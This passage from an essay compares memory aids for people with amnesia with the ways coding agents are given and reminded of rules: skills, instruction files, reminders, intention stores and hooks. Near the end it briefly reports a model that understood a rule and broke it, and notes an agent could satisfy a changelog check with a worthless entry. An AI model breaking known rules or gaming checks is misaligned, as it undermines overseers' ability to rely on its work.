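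A monthly calendar was less successful at first. The staff introduced it in her last two months, for jobs such as paying the insurance and checking the smoke detector. After discharge she used it less and less, then not at all for several months. About six months after leaving, she started using it again without direct help from staff or family, and her entries rose substantially. Kime and colleagues think her use of the older strategies carried over to the calendar. She may have stopped using it for a time because the staff introduced it late, or because it had no alarm.

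The study followed one patient and had no control condition. Kime and colleagues rule out spontaneous recovery because her injury was so long ago, and her flat test scores support this. But she also had rhymes to help her learn names, a photograph album, psychotherapy and constant help from her family, so we can't tell how much the chime and datebook helped on their own. The record of her checking is also imperfect, because she began keeping it herself after 33 days. Until then, the team counted only the hours that staff or her mother had initialled.

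She may also have been an unusually good case. Kime and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found such strategies transferred little outside rehabilitation and few gains lasted. Even with four staff meetings a week and a committed family, she needed more than two months to reach steady 100% compliance.

### Teaching the notebook in stages

Sohlberg and Mateer had already proposed a more formal course of notebook training in 1989. Gopi and colleagues describe its three stages:

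1. In acquisition, the patient learns what the sections of the notebook are.
2. In application, the patient learns how to record things in them.
3. In adaptation, the patient uses the notebook in everyday settings.

Sohlberg and Mateer tried this with a 19-year-old man with severe memory deficits. After six months of intensive training, he used the notebook independently, needed little daily help and got more done at work, though his memory was as bad as before. Like Kime's, this is a single case, but both patients benefited from the notebook after long training.

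JC, a young man who became amnesic after a haemorrhage from an aneurysm, developed his system over a much longer period. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997), a case history he co-wrote, was compiled from notes that he, his aunt and his clinical psychologist kept over ten years. When he entered rehabilitation, he reportedly could remember nothing from one minute to the next, and he kept refining his aids long afterwards. His history attracted attention because he did so well, so it shows what a patient can achieve but is a poor guide to the usual outcome.

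### Why a wrong guess can stick

Suppose a therapist asks which section of the notebook lists today's appointments, and corrects the patient when he guesses wrong. A healthy person would remember the correction, but a densely amnesic patient soon forgets the exchange. His answer may still leave a trace, because that kind of learning doesn't depend on remembering the event. The next time he hears the question, the wrong answer comes to mind a little more easily, and he doesn't remember that it was wrong. Giving the same answer again reinforces the mistake.

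Errorless learning avoids this by keeping the patient from guessing. Baddeley and Wilson tested it in 1994 with people with severe memory impairments, healthy older adults and healthy young adults. Gopi and colleagues explain that a learner in the errorful condition sees the start of a word, such as "BR", and guesses the rest, while a learner in the errorless condition gets the full word, "BREAD", right after the opening letters. All three groups learned better without guessing, and the patients gained the most.

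Later studies found similar benefits for names and for event-based prospective memory tasks. The method is slow because patients learn one item at a time over many trials. Preventing every mistake is also hard, so some researchers would prefer to call the method "error-reducing".

The method of vanishing cues also limits errors. The patient sees a definition and some letters of the word, with one letter removed after each success and one put back after each failure. Glisky and colleagues used this method over eight weeks to teach computer vocabulary to memory-impaired patients. The patients did better than with a method in which they guessed and then saw the answer. Hunkin and Parkin could not replicate the advantage, and found that patients improved with both methods.

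Learning by these methods can be rigid. Glisky's patients learned "loop" as the answer to "a repeated portion of a program". When the researchers reworded the definitions, the patients needed letter cues much more often than healthy learners did. A patient who learns to find the appointments page in response to one fixed question therefore may not find it when his wife words the question differently.

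In 1996, Squires, Hunkin and Parkin addressed this problem of transfer by training a patient with severe amnesia to use a notebook. They aimed to generalise to real life from paired-associate learning, in which a person learns to recall one item when given another. A notebook suits this kind of learning because the patient needs to associate a question, such as "where do I have to be at three?", with the right page.

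### The Baycrest smartphone programme

At Baycrest in Toronto, clinicians applied the same principles to phones. *Compensating for anterograde amnesia* (Svoboda and Richards, 2009) describes RR, a woman whose memory was impaired after surgery to remove a brain cyst. In an ABAB design, RR's everyday memory improved on objective and qualitative measures, and she found uses for the phone in many daily situations.

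In 2012 the team reported on ten people with moderate to severe memory impairment from various causes. The trainers used an errorless method, gradually withdrawing their cues. All ten people learned to use a smartphone or handheld organiser independently, and all ten did better in daily life, as measured by questionnaires and practical tasks. The improvement was still there at a follow-up three to eight months later. Family members living with six of the participants confirmed it.

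All ten participants succeeded, with a return to baseline in between, which is much stronger evidence than the single case of the woman with the datebook. But every participant had both the device and the training, so the design can show that people did better with a device they had learned to use, but not how much of the benefit came from the errorless method. Ordinary practice might also have worked, perhaps more slowly.

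The programme, called Memory Link, has continued since. Baycrest's *Research publications evaluating the Memory Link® program* lists studies of long-term maintenance and a 2023 study of early training. In the 2023 study, people's early proficiency with a mobile app predicted how well they learned to use digital aids in the real world.

### What an agent can do without

These patients had to get into the habit of opening the aid, learn where things were in it, and practise making entries. An agent with an instruction file doesn't need the habit, because it reads the file every time, starting with the first session. Kime's patient needed two months of daily practice to check the aid that reliably. However, according to *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory, a rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent works with something in that folder.

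Errorless learning also seems to have no direct use for an agent. A patient may remember the wrong answer and forget the correction. An agent has both in its context window during the session and keeps neither afterward. The same problem can arise, though, if the agent writes a wrong guess in a memory file and is corrected later in the conversation. Unless someone also corrects the file, the next session starts with the mistake and no sign of the correction.

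Trial runs of written procedures carry over best to agents. Like Kime's patient, an agent in a new session has no memory of what the writer meant, so if a step is missing, the agent will probably stop or guess badly. A maintainer can add the step and run the procedure again in another new session. Any improvement then comes from the new text or from chance, not from practice.

### Notes that load only on demand

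Loading every note at the start would avoid the need for a habit, but notes take up space in the context window. Many harnesses therefore keep long guides as skills, which the model opens only if the task seems to match the description. According to *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), the name and description loaded at the start take up roughly 100 tokens per skill.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that nine had adopted skills and that eight of those fetch a skill's instructions only on demand. According to *Cortex* (2026), the harness loads rules, but the agent has to choose skills. That choice is probabilistic, so the same agent may open a skill on one run and not on the next. A user can avoid this uncertainty by calling the skill by name.

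Daily notes can have the same weakness. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw, agent software that keeps a log file for each day. OpenClaw's documentation describes the logs for today and yesterday as "read at session start", but the harness does not appear to insert them into the agent's context. Instead, the default instruction file includes an instruction to read them. In the experiments, continuity between sessions was fairly unreliable. The study doesn't trace this to unread logs, but instructing an agent to read a file leaves more room for failure than inserting the file.

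Skills have an advantage over a patient's notebook because the agent always sees their descriptions, as if the patient always had the notebook's table of contents in view. If seeing the descriptions were enough, agents would open the right skill nearly every time.

### How often agents open the notes they need

Several teams measured this in 2026. In January, *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reported a test by Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js. The agents had to use features too new to be in their training data, and the documentation was in a skill. In 56% of cases the agent never opened the skill. The pass rate was 53%, the same as with no documentation.

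Vercel then tried two remedies:

- An explicit instruction in AGENTS.md to use the skill raised the opening rate above 95% and the pass rate to 79%. The wording mattered, though. In one test, an agent that had to open the skill first missed a necessary change to a configuration file, while an agent that had to explore the project first made it.
- An index of the documentation, placed directly in AGENTS.md, raised the pass rate to 100%.

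The index contained only the locations of the documentation files and an instruction to prefer those files to what the model learned in training, so the agent still had to open them. This suggests that a pointer in the loaded file may be enough to get an agent to open its notes, and the result doesn't show that agents can't use notes on demand. Vercel doesn't state how many tests it ran, but its pass rates would all fit a set of 19, in which case one test would change the pass rate by about five percentage points.

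Liu, Ji and colleagues ran a larger test in April 2026, described in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, with 84 tasks run three times each. Each task came with skills that people had written for it. Claude Opus 4.6 opened all of a task's skills in only 49% of its runs, and in 31% when the researchers added irrelevant ones. It passed 55.4% of runs when told to load all the skills, 51.2% when it chose for itself, and 43.5% when the irrelevant skills were added.

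Kimi K2.5, which ran in a different harness, opened at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude. Liu, Ji and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the harness, although the model differed too. Kimi passed about as often when it chose which skills to load (38.9%) as when it had to load them all (38.5%), so the extra reading did not improve its pass rate.

An unopened note doesn't always matter. In *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026), an agent opened an installed skill on its own in only 5 of 16 runs. But the skill was a profile of a well-known expert, and on the engineering tasks the agent already found 95–97% of the planted problems without it, so an agent may be right to leave such a file closed.

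A similar doubt applies to the results in *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026). Saha gave a coding agent a memory store with four notes relevant to its task, the tools to read them and guidance to do so. The agent completed the task without making any memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, the harness inserted an index of the notes at the start, and both times the agent consulted the store almost immediately. This agrees with Vercel's result, but Saha had only three such runs and built the memory tool.

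### Why agents leave relevant skills unopened

An agent could fail to open a skill because it doesn't recognise that the skill is relevant. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in October in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They took 82 tasks with known relevant skills, added more and more irrelevant skills, and ran three open-weight models three times in each condition.

| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills opened | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks passed in at least one of three runs |
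|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

The agents mostly stopped opening skills, and rarely opened the wrong ones. When the same models only had to choose from the full list of 1,000 skills, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. So they could recognise the skills they needed, but often didn't open them while working on the task.

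This looks much like the difference between knowing what to do and remembering to do it, which separated G.P. and V.B. from healthy people. The resemblance is only in the behaviour, and further tests with ten tasks point to causes with no obvious clinical counterpart. When the researchers replaced the details of the irrelevant skills with blanks of about the same length, the agents opened 63.9% of the relevant skills instead of 18.6%. Meaningful descriptions of the irrelevant skills seem to have drawn the agents away from the relevant ones. The length of the list was not the main problem, since the blanks kept it about the same.

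Reminding the agents to consider skills before starting helped, but they still opened only 44.6% of the relevant ones. In one run, an agent named three skills it planned to load, opened only the first and failed the task.

A separate selection step worked better. Before the agent started work, a model chose at most five skills from the list, and the agent saw only those. On the full set of tasks, with 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of relevant skills opened from 27.4% to 62.0% and the share of tasks passed from 38.6% to 51.6%. This is a bit like a carer opening the notebook at the right page. But the agent can't turn to a skill later if the selection leaves it out, and selection took a median of 19 seconds.

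Few projects have a thousand skills, and the decline with ten was small. This result matters less for a maintainer with a few well-separated guides than for someone who has installed a large public collection.

### Newer agents open skills more often

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest. *Learning by Doing* (November 2026) tested more recent ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with skills compiled from successful earlier runs. The agents read a skill in 93% to 100% of episodes across three benchmarks. Failure to open notes may therefore be a much smaller problem than it was at the start of the year.

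But the age of the models is not the only difference between the experiments. Skills drawn from earlier runs may fit the tasks unusually well, and reading a skill is an easier standard to meet than opening every relevant one. On one of the benchmarks, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its lower effort settings skipped the skill in 4–7% of episodes and passed only 16–18% of those. The low pass rate might be due to not reading the skill, or these might have been the hardest tasks.

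Agents can also learn from their instructions to consult their notes regularly, at least while the instructions are in context. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports on 25 games played by agents whose instructions included recalling memories before each decision. Every game that the agents won had at least one deliberate recall per decision. This shows that an agent can keep up the practice over a long run, though the recalls may not have caused the wins.

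Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, have planned 20,400 trials to separate the possible causes. They will run two recent models in four harnesses and vary the detail in the skill's name and description, the number of other skills, and the strength of the instruction to use them. They published the plan in November, without results. Most conditions have only ten runs, so comparing two of them will detect only differences of at least 40 percentage points.

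Their plan includes a calculation for workflows that depend on several skills. If an agent opens each of four necessary skills with a probability of 0.6, independently and with no second chance, it opens all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). At 0.95 each, it would open all four about 81% of the time. An opening rate that seems good enough for one note can therefore be too low for a procedure spread over four.

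For now, a rule that every session needs is safest in the file that the harness always loads. Longer guides can stay in separate files, with a line in the loaded file for where to find each one and when to open it. If a guide is essential to a job, the user can invoke it by name instead of relying on the agent to open it.

Checking a run's log to see which files the agent opened is also useful, because an agent can succeed without opening the relevant ones. In a smaller test by Liu, Chen and Zhang, Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly as many tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills as with none (62.2% against 64.9%), but the share of relevant skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. It could often manage without a guide to a technique, but it would have a harder time following a rule it hadn't read, such as one against touching a particular database, because the task itself might not reveal the rule.

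An agent may not use a note even when it reaches the context window. In the harder tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes included the correct value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. A patient may likewise check a notebook without acting on what it says. Kime's compliance figures count how often the patient checked her datebook when the chime sounded, so she could have scored 100% and still missed an appointment written in it.

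## Delivering a rule to an agent at the moment it applies

An agent can read a rule at the start of a session, need it three hours and several hundred steps later, and break it even though the text is still in its context window. Like people's intentions, an agent's can be time-based, such as "Stop the test server at six o'clock", or event-based, such as "Update the changelog before every release" (a changelog tells users what changed in each version). Time-based intentions pose an extra difficulty because a model has no clock and learns the time only from the harness or a tool.

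### Following a rule while doing something else

In March, Mittal (2026) tested a small version of this problem in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, putting the rule and the work in a single request. Each of 90 prompts contained a writing task and a formatting rule that a program could check, such as "use no commas" or "end with this exact phrase". Mittal then added more work, such as a trivia question, one or more maths problems, or an article to summarise. The experiments used over 8,000 prompts and the models o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

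The models followed the rule 86–89% of the time when they had no extra work. Adding extra work lowered compliance in all 18 combinations of model and task. Mittal reports drops of 2–21%, but those in the main results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Each model did worst when it also had to solve five maths problems.

Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required ending fell by 50 points, and the other two models' by 17. Compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall at all. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. But the pattern makes sense, because a ban applies to every word the model writes, while a required ending becomes relevant only after hundreds of words about something else. "Never edit the generated files" is like the ban, and "update the changelog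 before every release" is more like the ending.

Mittal also tried putting the rule under a prominent heading and closing the prompt with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to 90–100%. This probably overstates the reminder's effect, because the new prompts also dropped the original writing task, which left the models with less work. In a separate experiment, Mittal gave the models one to five rules at once and added or removed only the closing reminder. The reminder raised compliance by an average of 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the model, and lowered it in some conditions.

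Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test on newer models. The test also provides little evidence about long sessions, since every prompt was independent of the others.

### Recognising the trigger

Suppose a user tells an assistant that his cello is in the boot of the taxi. They discuss other things for a while, and then he writes, "I've arrived." A good assistant would mention the cello, even though he never asked for a reminder.

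*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,265 tasks, each with a constraint near the start, a series of distracting turns, and a trigger that makes the constraint matter. In some tasks the trigger comes with another request. In others the constraint no longer applies when the trigger arrives, for example because the user has already restored a security setting, and the assistant should not bring it up.

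The table gives the share of tasks that three configurations handled correctly.

| Model | Trigger alone | Trigger with another request | Constraint has lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 was better at giving reminders when they were due, but it still gave a needless one in more than half of the cases where the instruction had lapsed. It would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark without those cases. A needless reminder only wastes a sentence in a conversation, but an agent could do real damage by acting on a lapsed instruction.

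In most of these failures, GPT-4o could still recall the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues asked about it directly, the model answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in contexts of 100,000 tokens. Over the same range of context lengths, the rate at which it raised the constraint unprompted fell from above 90% to below 40%. This again resembles the behaviour of G.P., who needed a reminder to start.

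In tasks about keeping track of a changing situation, GPT-4.1's score rose from 57.4% to 100% when the user explicitly said that a reminder would be welcome. With 40,000 tokens of context, it rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. The request also produced more false alarms. Rules in an instruction file are normally explicit, so an agent should find them easier to apply than most of the reminders in TriggerBench.

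### Why a search can miss the rule

A maintainer with many rules might prefer to store them and have the harness search for the relevant ones. Many memory systems do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The system retrieves the stored notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the current message.

This works badly when the rule doesn't resemble its trigger. "I've arrived" is not close to "the cello is in the boot". Similarly, an agent about to run `git tag v2.4.0` is about to make a release, but the command shares no words with the rule "update the changelog before every release".

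In three of TriggerBench's five categories, over 94% of constraints share no content words with their triggers. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% overall when given the whole conversation, but only 51.6% when it relied on a search for the most similar turns. It did slightly better, at 62.3%, with a memory system that always kept important facts in context.

Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to avoid this overlap, so the problem is probably less common in practice. In *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) used a language model to write 48 similar dialogues without checking them against the search system. Only 17% of the dialogues in one batch and 29% in the other were hard for the search.

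For the hard cases, Groff keeps a ledger of commitments, each with a date or a condition. When a commitment comes due, the notes linked to it get a boost:

score = similarity × (1 + 0.3)

The boost would raise a linked note's similarity score from 0.40 to 0.52, placing it above an unrelated note at 0.50. On 22 hard tasks, the boosted search put the right note in the top five 21 times, while ordinary search never did. In 53 tests, the boosted search never wrongly promoted a commitment that the user had already dealt with.

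However, Groff filled the ledger from the answer key, so the test assumes that someone has recorded every commitment correctly. The ledger also has to detect the trigger, and when another writer reworded 16 triggers, its matching rules missed 3 of them.

### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a psychological test resembling a board game that researchers use to study ageing and clinical impairment. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any postponed task is due. It might have to take asthma medication at 21:00, or book an appointment when a slot opens on a website. The clock and ten other sources of information stay hidden unless the agent checks them, and the menu of actions includes decoys.

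The score, called Set-F1, penalises both missed tasks and false alarms:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of due tasks the agent carried out on time, FP is the number of actions it took that were not due, and FN is the number of due tasks it missed. An agent that carried out 60 of the 81 scored tasks on time and took 20 actions that were not due would score 120 / (120 + 20 + 21), or about 75%. An agent that chose every action at every step would score badly because most of those actions would count toward FP.

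Liu and Gabriel tested eight models with several kinds of help. The reminders periodically prompted the models to consider checking the hidden sources.

| Help | Average score | False alarms, all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 |
| A to-do list that the agent updates | 62.8% | 134 |
| Reminders that the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic reminder every 60 simulated minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
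| Automatic reminder every 30 simulated minutes | 57.8% | 489 |

The automatic reminders more than doubled the false alarms and lowered the average score. Reminders every half hour did help agents catch tasks that depended on hidden information other than the time, but the agents still caught only 15.8% of these tasks. More checking wasn't enough either, since a setup in which three subagents suggested what to check made 1,661 queries, against 106 for the unaided agents, and scored 45.2%.

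Optional reminders lead only because of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the to-do list would be slightly ahead, at 65.0% against 64.1%. All the runs used the same simulated week, so small differences mean little. The highest single score was 79.1%, from GPT-5.4 with optional reminders.

### Keeping track of what is still due

When a to-do list is in the context window, the model has to update each item and track when it is due. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) gave part of this work to ordinary code. Its intention store records each intention with a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). If a user asks an agent to call an insurance desk at 15:00, the trigger is the time, the action is the call, and the status is pending until the call is made or cancelled.

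1. **Form.** The model turns the request into a record: trigger 15:00, action "call the insurance desk", status pending.
2. **Revise.** At each later step, the model looks for changes to existing intentions. If the user moves the call to 16:00, code changes the trigger. It can also replace the action or cancel the record.
3. **Filter.** Code removes from view every record that can't be due yet, such as one for another day. It keeps those that depend on something the agent hasn't checked.
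4. **Decide.** The model checks any hidden source it needs and selects the actions that are due. Code then marks those records as done.

On PM-Bench, DeepSeek-Chat scored 67.7% without the store and 82.9% with it. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, improved from 4.2% to 66.2%. DeepSeek scored lower with each of six conventional memory systems, which retrieve notes about the past, than with no memory system.

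The DeepSeek run took 16.4 minutes with the store, compared with 1.3 without it, and used about two and a half times as many tokens. Zhao and Wu did not test the four steps separately, so it isn't clear which matter most. The store also suits PM-Bench unusually well, because the three kinds of revision it handles (rescheduling, replacing and cancelling) are the same three that the benchmark includes.

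Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, describe a more flexible system called PRO-MEMORY. It records a goal and any condition for acting on it, but leaves the exact action open. It also has four phases:

1. **Formation.** The model identifies a goal in a new message and links the goal to that message as evidence.
2. **Maintenance.** The goal stays pending even if nobody mentions it again. Later messages about it become further evidence.
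3. **Initiation.** When something relevant happens, the model rereads the linked messages and decides whether to act, wait or look something up. It can also conclude that someone has already met the goal or withdrawn it.
4. **Enactment.** The system combines the resulting action with whatever the agent was going to do anyway. It then retires a one-off goal but keeps a recurring one.

The changelog rule applies to every release, so a system that retired it after the first would break it at the second. With a one-off request such as the insurance call, the risk is keeping it too long. In one PM-Bench example, the user cancelled that call. PRO-MEMORY dropped the request, but a conventional memory system later proposed making the call.

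Across five models, PRO-MEMORY averaged 73.2% on PM-Bench, compared with 47.9% for agents with no memory system. Bei and colleagues also switched off parts of it on two Claude models:

- Discarding pending goals after each event cost only about 2 points. The agent's own context window was still available, which may explain why the loss was so small.
- Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones cost Claude Haiku 4.5 about 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms.
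- Leaving one-off goals active after the agent had acted on them increased false alarms on both models.

So the larger measured benefit came from rereading the original request before acting. The comparison with other systems favors PRO-MEMORY a little, because on the Claude models it also received feedback after each simulated day and its competitors did not. In repeated runs on three models, PRO-MEMORY led the strongest competitor by an average of 3.9 points with feedback and 1.9 without.

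*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest competitor on average, in which a second model watches the agent, keeps notes, and at each step sends either a reminder or nothing. Wu and colleagues also tested it on 85 command-line tasks, which are closer to what coding agents do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45.9% with the reminders and 37.6% without, a difference of seven tasks. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 passed two more tasks with the reminders. The method requires an extra call to Opus at every step.

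In a separate set of 278 customer-service tasks, letting the second model stay silent made little difference. Sonnet passed 61.2% of the tasks when the second model could stay silent, 61.5% when the second model had to send a reminder every time, and 58.6% when Sonnet was shown all the notes. Choosing which note to show may therefore matter more than choosing when to stay silent, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

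### Five ways to deliver the changelog rule

Most maintainers already know what triggers a standing rule, so they can do without an intention store and only need to choose how the rule reaches the agent when the trigger occurs.

| Method | For the changelog | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load at the start | Put the rule in the instruction file | A few tokens in every session, even without a release | The agent doesn't act on it at the release |
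| Repeat at intervals | Have the harness add the rule every 20 steps | More tokens and repeated interruptions | The release falls between reminders, or the agent edits the changelog for no reason |
| Attach to a file or tool | Load the rule when the agent opens the file with the version number | Someone has to find the right file | The release doesn't involve that file, or the agent opens it for another purpose |
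| Trigger with a hook | Show the rule when the agent tries to run a release command | Someone has to write and maintain the hook | The hook misses an unusual command or reacts to a harmless one |
| Enforce in code | Make the release script stop if the new version has no entry | The script needs exceptions, for example for emergency releases | It blocks a legitimate release or accepts a worthless entry |

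Loading the rule at the start is easy but unreliable. *TellOnce* (2026) measured how often six models followed preferences that users had expressed in earlier corrections. Giving the agent only the relevant rules made little difference, with 54.0% compliance compared with 55.0% when it received every rule. Compliance rose to 70.1% when the system also checked the agent's actions and output against the rules.

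*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OPENDEV, an agent that receives short reminders just before points where it tends to go wrong, such as declaring a job finished with items still on its to-do list. The harness limits how many times it repeats some of these reminders, then lets the agent's decision stand. The developers found that agents complied more often when reminders arrived as user messages than as system messages, though they give no figures for this.

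Attaching a rule to a file can be precise. In Saha's coding experiment, the harness delivered one note when the agent first touched the relevant file, about 20 seconds into one run and 7 minutes into the other. The harness produced no false alarms in 75 checks. Attaching the changelog rule to the changelog itself would be a mistake, though, because the rule would load only after the agent had remembered to open that file.

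An agent may also need to be given a rule again during a long session, because compaction can remove what it read earlier. Saha gave a small Claude model ten facts once and then forced 108 compactions. The facts were missing from 106 of the summaries. In another run, the harness put the facts back after each of 138 compactions. That run cost 36% more, partly for reasons unrelated to the reminders. There was only one run of each kind.

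Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* lists enforcing project rules among the uses of hooks. One for the changelog could work like this:

1. The agent asks to run `git tag v2.4.0`.
2. Before running the command, the harness passes it to the hook.
3. The hook recognises a release and looks for a 2.4.0 heading in the changelog.
4. If the heading is missing, the hook refuses the command and gives the reason.
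5. The agent receives that reason in place of the command's output. It can write the entry and try again.

*YUL* (2026), a paper on software security for coding agents, describes the same cycle of refusal and retry. The hook has to run before the command, since a reminder after the release comes too late. A milder hook could show the rule and let the command through, but the agent could then ignore the rule.

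Hooks can cause false alarms too. One that reacted to the word "release" would fire when the agent was only reading release notes. *Decision Context* (2026) warns that a rule delivered in a case it doesn't fit can make the output worse than it would be with no stored rules. *OPRD* (2026), a study of reminders for coding agents, sensibly kept a reminder only if its trigger was visible during the work and the researchers could check whether the agent took the right next step. When no reminder qualified, the agent received none.

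Code is especially useful for hard limits because, unlike a prompt, it can stop a loop. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar systems with a limit of 30 iterations per phase. No phase exceeded the limit in the system whose software enforced it. When the limit was only stated in the prompt, phases often ran over, and one reached 67 iterations. The systems used different harnesses, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

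Understanding a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, either. In the *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) tests, a weaker model read a rule, showed it understood the rule, and broke it anyway. The developers moved two rules into hooks. They then found that a session could run with its hooks inactive and show no error, so they had one hook write the time and a running count to a file each time it fired. A maintainer can check that file to confirm the hook was working.

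Code can check whether an entry exists more easily than whether it is any good, so an agent could satisfy the changelog hook with "various improvements". *ZORO* (2026) adds the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan and asks the agent to prove that it followed them. Agents followed rules more often with this system than without it, though someone still has to judge whether the proof is convincing.

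The changelog rule is probably best handled by a line in the instruction file that describes a good entry and a check in the release script that requires one. The script also covers people who make releases by hand. If the project has no release script, a hook is the next best place for the check. A scheduled job is better for the six o'clock rule because it can stop the server whether or not the agent is working. A hook that runs only at the agent's next command may run too late or not at all.

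### Where the pager comparison breaks down

A hook that shows a rule at the right moment resembles NeuroPage, the paging service that helped people with brain injuries carry out more of their planned tasks. Both include what to do along with the alert. PM-Bench's automatic reminders are more like a plain alarm, because they prompt the agent to consider checking something without naming the task. Their poor results don't show that a specific, well-timed message would fail.

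A pager goes off only at set times, so staff have to turn "take the tablets with breakfast" into a message at eight o'clock, which arrives even if breakfast is late. A hook can respond to the event itself, such as the release command, like a carer in the room who can see when breakfast arrives. It can also block the agent from continuing, whereas a patient can switch off the pager and carry on.

The NeuroPage trials counted whether people completed the tasks they had chosen, so they also provide little evidence about false alarms, such as how often a message might lead someone to do a task twice. Unnecessary actions are a large part of the problem for agents, so a test of any new reminder should count them.

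Unlike the patients who kept their gains after returning the pager, an agent will need the hook for as long as the rule applies.

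## Wording and arranging the entries

Even when a hook shows an entry at exactly the right moment, the agent has only the words to go on, like a patient with severe amnesia reading a note in his own handwriting. An entry that asks either of them to act should contain four things:

- the trigger, meaning when the entry applies;
- the action;
- the place to find whatever the action needs, such as a file, a command or a cupboard;
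- a way to record that the job is finished.

The note "Sort out the tablets" gives only a vague action. A better note is "After breakfast, take the tablets from today's compartment of the box by the kettle, then tick today on the chart", which includes the time, the specific action, the location and a way to record that it's done. The tick matters because a patient who forgets taking the tablets may take them again.

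### If-then plans

An implementation intention is a plan that ties an action to a specific cue. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* (Zemsky and Gillen, 2025) gives the example "when I brush my teeth in the morning, then I will take my medications". Because the person has made this link in advance, brushing their teeth brings the medications to mind more or less automatically. With a plan like "I'll take them in the morning", they have to notice the right moment unaided.

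The evidence for if-then plans in people with memory impairment is thin. Zemsky and Gillen reviewed 31 studies of strategies for memory, attention and planning after brain injury, and they list if-then plans among the strategies that help. But the studies' outcome measures differed too much for the results to be combined, and the review's discussion of memory gives no success rate for if-then plans alone. One randomised trial it cites combined daily routines with to-do lists, calendars and putting tasks in order, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. *Fostering Self-Management of Everyday Memory in Older Adults* (Hertzog, Pearman and colleagues, 2021) calls if-then plans, or "implementation intentions", highly effective, but it covers normal ageing rather than amnesia.

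If the usual explanation is right, the link has to last from when the person makes the plan until the cue appears, and a densely amnesic person may lose it within minutes. Repetition might still build the link, as it did between the chime and the datebook for Kime's patient. An agent forms no such link, so only the sentence structure can carry over, and finding out whether it helps would take experiments on agents.

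### Steps, labels and ticks

Therapists also split tasks into steps. In goal management training, people learn to pause when they get distracted, return to their goal and divide the work into subtasks. Zemsky and Gillen also describe an approach where the patient sets a goal, plans the steps, carries them out and reviews the result with a carer. Someone who wants to get dressed and take their medicine might plan to set alarms and put up visual reminders at home. Patients improved on goals they had trained for and on goals they had not.

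A label, such as a note about keys on the front door, puts the reminder where the person needs to act, so they see it without having to open a notebook. The review mentions visual reminders only as part of an example, so it offers little evidence on how well labels work alone.

For an agent, the closest equivalent of a label is a comment at the top of a file, or an error message that names the right command. Unlike a label on a door, these can be overridden by other instructions. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that text in a project's files reaches the model as tool output, so the model will probably follow the instruction file over a comment that contradicts it.

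People often write a list and then fail to use it properly. Hertzog and colleagues describe shoppers who leave the list in the car, or who don't look at it or tick items off in the shop. In interviews, people could explain how they made lists but said little about how they used them. Ticking off a one-off task matters even more for an agent working from notes, because otherwise it can't tell in the next session that the task is done.

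### What projects write in their files

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder. In the average project, rules made up 52.6% of the statements, descriptions 29.8%, and references such as commands and pointers 17.6%.

The most common subjects for rules were code conventions (in 74.4% of projects with such files), building and delivering the software (72.6%) and how the agent should work (67.3%). About half the projects had a rule telling the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier survey of 2,300 files, which found security requirements in only 14.5% of them.

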